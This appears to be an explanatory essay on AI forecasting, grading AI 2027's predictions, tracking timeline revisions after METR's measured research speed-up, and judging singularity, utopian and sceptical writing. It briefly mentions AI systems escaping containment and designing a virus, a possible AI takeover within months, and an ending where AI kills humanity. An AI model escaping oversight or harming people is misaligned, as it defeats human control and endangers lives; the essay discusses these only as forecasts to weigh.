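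The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. The result for time horizons depended even more on what progress was compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had shown people. Readers who had seen only the graph could fairly call that prediction wrong.

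At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027, when the story's rapid phase begins, become 32. The rapid phase then starts at the end of 2027, and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. By July 2026, AI 2027's own preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75 percent, which would move the two dates to August 2027 and the end of 2028. Todd, the only outside grader among these, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

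None of these grades covers the part of the story that frightened people. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim such as "the model was aligned" (that it has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong. The political plot also deserves less trust than the technical one, judging by Kokotajlo's earlier work. His 2021 year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated chatbots and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the scenario's technical claims held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not.

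### Dates that moved in both directions

During 2025 the authors' dates moved later. Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrected model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November it was 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier models had, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

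Newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their predicted date for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that some reports had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one. In the invented example above, that mistake alone would produce an apparent two-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

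In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates only slightly but changed the method. They accepted that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would amount to automated coding, and that disagreement about the accelerating curve could lead to vastly different predictions. One reader of the December model had found that removing the acceleration pushed its forecast for automated coding back to 2042. The team now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies.

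The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. That is roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029. In the November update, the forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

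Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). They calculated that the 1.7-fold speed-up METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of AI 2027.

They then estimated a date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gave mid-2028. The median date was February 2027 in the simulations from their main model where AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. It was later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May.

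That last method needs care. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of all, the model gave a less than 4 percent chance that the figure would be so high by November. The remaining simulations are therefore the extreme ones, and selecting runs that match one observation doesn't correct the model if its structure is wrong.

The measurement could also be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 15 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4 percent should then put the chance that the speed-up is real at only 18 percent. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted METR more and their own model less, which is defensible given the weaknesses they had listed in August. But METR called its figure for AI's share of the acceleration a guess, and its public report omits the evidence for its finding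 that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Other people moved their dates too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after the METR study the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. The same post has a section on the many sceptics whom the evidence has not persuaded.

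### Learning, or a claim that cannot lose?

It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but honest revisions should not all go the same way, because a forecaster who knows that the next revision will be later should make it now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is a better pattern than a date that slips by a year every year. The team also stated its probabilities in advance, paid people to find mistakes and announced that the latest result had been very unlikely under its own model, which shows that evidence can count against its forecasts.

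The size of the revisions is less reassuring. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts was 2035. By November, he and his colleagues gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. A single report about one company caused much of that change, so the January forecast was far less certain than its date suggested, and the November forecast may be too.

The milestones have changed as well. The 2025 forecast was about a superhuman coder with exact requirements for speed and number. The team then switched to an "automated coder" that a company would keep rather than its human programmers, and in November switched again to an automated researcher. There were reasons for each change, but by Popper's rule a new definition makes a new claim, and the old claim must still be judged separately.

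As a story, AI 2027 could hardly be wrong, because its authors had called 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder, not a probable one. That could still be true if the year passed without one. The November update is easier to test, because all of them now say that the more advanced milestone will probably arrive in 2027. If they mean 70 percent and a sceptic says 20, the odds will shift towards them by a factor of 3.5 if the milestone arrives that year, and towards the sceptic by a factor of about 2.7 if it doesn't.

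Judges would still have trouble with the wording. No company will ever have to choose between its AI researchers and the best human team in the world, so judges will have to guess which it would prefer. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and judges could disagree about whether a given pause counts as one. AI 2027 could reduce both problems by specifying in advance how large METR's estimate of the speed-up should be by mid-2027, and how low it would have to be for the 2027 date to be abandoned.

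## When does writing about the future become utopian or dystopian speculation?

AI 2027 came with a model and dates that outsiders could check, but most accounts of a coming paradise or catastrophe have neither. Such speculation has four common faults: the writer chose the ending for its moral appeal, considered only one path, left out the steps between the present and the ending, or named no observation that would count against the story. These are roughly the opposite of the qualities that make an extrapolation rigorous, and they appear in both hopeful and fearful writing.

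### Four marks of speculation

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote the version of AI 2027 in which AI kills everyone. They then added a version in which humanity survives because they wanted to show a more hopeful possibility. That ending could still happen, but their wish to include it is not evidence that it will. Von Foerster and his co-authors made a similar choice about a fearful ending in 1960 when they replaced death by choking with death by squeezing, since nothing in their equation favoured either.

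The second mark of utopian or dystopian speculation is that it describes only one path the future could take. In the 2008 special report by Zorpette and Horgan, the science journalist John Horgan summarised the future that Kurzweil's followers hope for, in which people become cyborgs, then upload their minds into computers and live happily forever in cyberspace. This story leaves out other possible outcomes, such as uploading working but being too expensive, or most people preferring to keep their bodies.

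One dystopian example is an analogy that Yudkowsky gave the journalist Ezra Klein: people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants, and superintelligent machines would pay us just as little attention. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes it in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he accuses Yudkowsky of sloppy thinking. The analogy shows that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without hating it. But people also reroute roads to protect newts, and the analogy gives no reason to think that machines would treat us like the ants rather than the newts, so Yudkowsky and Soares need the other arguments in their book to support that claim.

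Missing steps in a story about the future are easiest to see when it moves from one field to another. Horgan reports that believers in mind uploading concede that no existing device could copy a mind, but predict that tiny robots will soon enter the brain and record everything its neurons do. Nobody can yet say what the robots would have to record. Andrew Schwartz, who builds brain implants, told Horgan that nobody has any idea how the brain encodes memories.

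In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer suing several AI companies, criticises a newspaper column that asks readers to imagine rogue AIs escaping from their containers and designing an unstoppable virus. He thinks the escape is plausible and says that such things already happen. But someone would also have to make and release the virus, and it would have to behave in human bodies as it did in the design. We can learn little about these later steps from evidence that AIs can escape.

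The fourth mark is unfalsifiability, which Barnett and colleagues claimed to find in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with mixed success. Another example is a reader's 2009 comment on Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008), which attacks the whole idea of a singularity. The reader argued that you can't see a singularity when you are in the middle of one, and that several have already happened, caused by the pocket calculator, consumer credit, skateboards and better glue. On this view, no experience of ordinary life could count against a singularity.

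A story with all four marks can still come true, but its writer hasn't given you a reason to expect it to.

### How "if" turns into "since"

A year before he wrote about the singularity, the German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann described a subtler fault in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement (*If and Then*, Nordmann 2007). A writer begins with a conditional, such as "if scientists could end ageing, we would have to decide who gets the treatment". The sentence is true and doesn't commit the writer to predicting that ageing will end, but its second half already makes the decision sound urgent. A few pages later, the writer treats the condition as fact and is preparing for a world without ageing.

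Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that scientists will end ageing this century, and a 90 percent chance of a bitter fight over access if they do. The chance of that fight is then 4.5 percent. People who debate access on the assumption that ageing will end are treating the fight as 90 percent likely.

Nordmann blamed opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters, because someone who argues passionately against immortality also helps to make it seem imminent. One of his examples is a 2006 *Guardian* article that described a future of routine brain implants within 30 years and a life expectancy of 110. The article called this anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Pierre Wack's warning to planners about middle scenarios also applies here, since an extreme prediction looks moderate when presented alongside more extreme ones.

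Nordmann's best example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop, which noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface in 2002, and 40 bits about four years later. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, such communication might be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, or roughly one word a minute, whereas people speak at about 160. Neither exponential nor linear growth from these figures gives the workshop's date. If the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have matched speech by about 2013, while if it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, they would have reached four words a minute in 2020.

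Nordmann objected that selecting letters by this method demanded great concentration, and that no trend led from it to the communication of thoughts. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Francis Willett reported that a woman with motor neurone disease could communicate at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. With a large vocabulary, the computer got about one word in four wrong. The forecast for 2020 had failed, but the researchers got around the difficulty Nordmann had identified by decoding the woman's attempts to speak instead of having her select letters. His distinction between helping a patient and reading a mind still holds, because the device picked up signals for moving the mouth.

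He contrasted this with a similar conditional about global warming: if present trends continue, the sea will submerge the Netherlands. People responded with questions about the present, such as whether the trend was real and what could be done to stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water.

Nordmann also considered ethical attention scarce. While philosophers debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods at the flick of a switch.

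### Should anyone study unlikely futures?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists refused to discuss a technology until it was likely, scientists would have no ethical guidance while deciding what to develop. She argued that ethicists should put their effort where it protects or creates the most value. This sometimes means preparing for a very unlikely event, because a terrible enough outcome can justify precautions.

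The arithmetic supports Roache, up to a point. A 0.1 percent chance of a billion deaths means a million expected deaths, ten times as many as from a problem that is certain to kill 100,000. But if the true chance is 0.001 percent, the certain problem is ten times worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group and the sceptics gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than 160. Nobody can use Roache's rule to decide what to work on until they have settled which probability to use, and Nordmann complained that people skip precisely that question. Roache also needs to compare what work on each problem would achieve, because working on a huge danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce may be a poor use of time.

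Nordmann's weakest example is artificial intelligence. He quoted a 2006 essay in which Nick Bostrom wrote that picturing 2050 without human-level AI requires "a big assumption". Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain event as if it were as likely as not, and called the subject one that "remains incredible". But Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility. In spring 2026, the median date for AGI among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 2050. Anyone who had followed Nordmann's advice would have started thinking about AGI very late.

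It is less clear whether the early thinkers used their head start well. Butterick counts 142 copyright cases against AI companies in the United States, and stories about superintelligence did little to prepare anyone for these lawsuits.

Nordmann's claim about attention is partly testable. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but it doesn't cover research grants or philosophers' working hours, which really are limited.

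A compromise is to judge imaginary cases by their purpose. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* argues that extreme cases are easier to justify in basic moral philosophy, if its principles are supposed to hold everywhere, than in applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent problems. Nordmann accepts something close to this. Descartes, for example, learned from imagining a demon who deceived him about everything, without believing that the demon existed. Roache is right that unlikely futures deserve some study, as long as those who study them keep their conclusions conditional and say how likely the condition is.

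### Does a resemblance to religion count against a forecast?

Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and borrowed the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds" (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). In the Christian story of the Rapture, Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.

Scholars of religion have compared singularity forecasts with religious prophecy in detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci) attributes the belief that people will upload their minds into transcendently intelligent machines to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, which pervade Western culture. Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims to ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both the claims and the texts describe a divided, unsatisfying world that will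 soon be replaced by a perfect one, where believers receive new bodies. The ancient texts promise glorified bodies, while Kurzweil and Moravec predict software ones. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, who sold millions of books about biblical prophecy.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds the same longing in writers who thought of themselves as scientific. The biologist Julian Huxley hoped in 1957 that science would largely overcome the "miserable frustrations of our existence". Kurzweil expects that people will eventually turn much of the matter in the universe into computers and so fill it with "spirit".

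These parallels help explain why the story spreads and why it often ends in immortality or judgement. They also weaken any argument that a singularity is likely because many people, or brilliant people, believe in it. Suppose 70 percent of technology enthusiasts would believe in a coming singularity if one were coming, and 60 percent would believe in it even if one were not, because the story appeals to them. Their belief would then be weak evidence, favouring a singularity by less than 1.2 to 1. Horgan made this point in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, writing that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists whose faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

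The singularity forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show that it is false. Nuclear war also resembles the end of the world in Revelation, but it is a real danger because the missiles exist. Finding out whether an intelligence explosion is possible requires studying computers and research, not just the history of the idea.

Some evidence also counts against the cultural explanation. Geraci notes that people in Japan commonly take a different approach to robots and AI. If forecasts of advanced AI came mainly from Jewish and Christian culture, researchers from Asia should be more doubtful of them. But in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. Geraci is therefore less likely to be right about the dates, but he could still be right about uploading,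 because people can expect capable machines without expecting to upload their minds into them.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) concluded in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that believers in the singularity must be fideists, people who hold a belief on faith alone, because neither reasoning nor observation supports the belief. Commenters in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a LessWrong thread, spotted a problem with this conclusion. One of them had read in the paper that arguments for the singularity exist and that it would debunk them. Someone who believes in the singularity because of a bad argument isn't relying on faith alone, even though they are mistaken.

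I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines may be wrong, but it gives a reason to believe in the Singularity other than faith. The Bringsjords also made the charge of faith before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research, which METR did in 2026. Some people surely do hold the belief on faith, and the label fits them whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### Confident denial

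Sceptics can speculate too. In the same 2008 special report, Steven Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He pointed out that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which he had heard about as a child but which never became reality.

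Pinker's principle is right, but his list has the second mark, because it contains only failures. The same magazines and comics also predicted Moon landings and pocket telephones. If a fifth of such predictions came true, that record would justify doubting a singularity, but not claiming there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. Pinker also didn't say what would count as a reason. His statement was about the evidence in 2008, so it doesn't cover what METR and others have measured since.

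Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) declared that belief in "even mildly human-like AI" required considerable delusion, since spreadsheets and databases have no minds. Four and a half years later, millions of people were chatting with ChatGPT. The writer had assumed that future software would be no different from the software of the day, which leaves out the steps in between, as the tiny robots example does.

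In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticized both AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi describes both as resting on a chain of steps from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and objects that nobody had observed the required steps. A year later, METR's finding is at least a partial observation of the first step. Checking a story step by step is the right method, but El Louadi also says both works predict that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years, whereas humanity survives in one of AI 2027's two endings.

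The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins do have little in common with programs that recommend films. She adds that scientists who talk about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Her argument is a useful warning about marketing, but it would be unfalsifiable as a reply to a forecast, because nothing a machine did could make a loose term precise. A forecaster can avoid the term by asking whether one named program will do most of a company's research by a stated date.

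The computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoided these faults in *The Singularity Is Far*, a denial he wrote after reading Kurzweil. He allowed that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains within a century, but thought this less likely than his readers commonly supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or disease. He could adjust that estimate as evidence came in, whereas someone who sees no reason at all to expect a singularity can only reverse their view completely.

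### What fiction can contribute

The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson thinks that forecasting consists of studying history, looking closely at the present and then guessing. Science fiction writers at least admit that they are guessing, he writes in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*. He contrasts a futurist, who charges $10,000 and tells you to change your business plan, with a novelist, who charges $10 and says that something could happen. In his view, one guess is of little use, but many different guesses let people imagine a range of futures and consider what each would require them to do now.

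Robinson also reads stories about the future as metaphors for how the present feels. He dismisses the singularity as a prediction, but he thinks that as a metaphor it expresses a fear that science and technology have acquired a momentum people no longer control. He may well be right about many readers. Like the comparison with religion, though, this explains why the idea appeals to people without showing whether it is true.

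Robinson's own forecasts show how hard it is to stay within the limits he recommends. He writes that long isolation in spaceships will "probably not work", and two sentences later that people will not go to the stars "because it can't happen". He has turned "probably not" into "cannot", the reverse of the slide Nordmann describes. He then predicts, in what he calls a guess, that people will reform capitalism, law by law, until it is sustainable. He considers a ruinous future possible but less plausible, because it assumes that human beings are stupid, cowardly and bad at cooperating. He gives some evidence for his prediction, including our ancestors' survival of earlier climate changes, but he also relies heavily on its moral appeal.

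Another novelist, Bruce Sterling, gave a talk on the singularity in San Francisco in June 2004. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he called it "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age, since it was nearly 2005 and the world was still intelligible. That criticism was premature, because the period Vinge had forecast had not yet begun. Sterling's stronger objection was that nobody had defined intelligence, and that with undefined terms it is easy to divide by zero and reach infinite speed.

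He then imagined the details that enthusiasts leave out, which novelists can do well. People living after a singularity wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, and most of their lives would seem banal to them. Several singularities might arrive at different times. He also suggested ways to slow a runaway technology, including a Nobel prize for scientists who show restraint and, more grimly, a world government that takes power after a disaster and imposes intense surveillance. These ideas help forecasters who consider only one path by giving them more possibilities to assign probabilities to, though they aren't evidence about what will happen.

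Sterling said that in his own genre it is better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". For the same reason, nobody can work out how likely an outcome is by counting the stories that depict it. If 90 out of 100 novels about AI end in disaster, that is mainly evidence that disasters sell novels.

### Rapid progress without an assumed superintelligence

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an alternative to both utopia and dystopia in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She may be right, but a conclusion is not refuted by being comforting, or by being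 frightening and resembling the Book of Revelation.

The position has since become more specific. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation on 10 November, the same day that AI 2027's forecasters moved their dates forward. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they also expect people and organisations to change slowly, and expect this to set the pace of social change more than AI's abilities do.

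Kapoor and his co-authors reject two opposing views. One is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a belief they find among both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other is that existing professions and rules are fixed, and technology has to adapt to them. In their medical example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the sceptic has identified the right obstacle but should also ask whether trials could be made faster and still be safe.

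This view does better on the four marks than most. It names the steps between an invention and its effects, and it includes a test. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can easily check and open-ended work such as original research. In their first trials, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the trials with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that will count against part of the researchers' case.

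Slow institutions may not slow AI research itself, which is the hardest objection to the view that they will hold back AI's effects. A hospital needs regulators, doctors and patients to cooperate before it can use a new drug, but an AI company needs almost nobody's permission to automate its own research, and its staff are unusually keen users of AI. Research could therefore speed up enormously inside a few companies while the rest of society hardly changes. Slow institutions also delay benefits more reliably than harms, because criminals can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without getting anyone's approval.

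Kapoor and colleagues want to make society more resilient to AI's dangers, and call resilience the most neglected defence. But resilience depends on slow institutions, so their account of how organisations change suggests that it could arrive late.

Their answer to the first half depends on the gap between checkable and open-ended work. AI research involves a lot of both. A researcher can often test an idea by training a model and checking its score, but has to use judgement to decide which ideas are worth the computing power. If that judgement remains scarce, people will continue to limit the pace of research. If companies can replace most of it with huge numbers of cheap, automatically scored experiments, AI could speed up its own development even if reviewers still reject the papers it writes.
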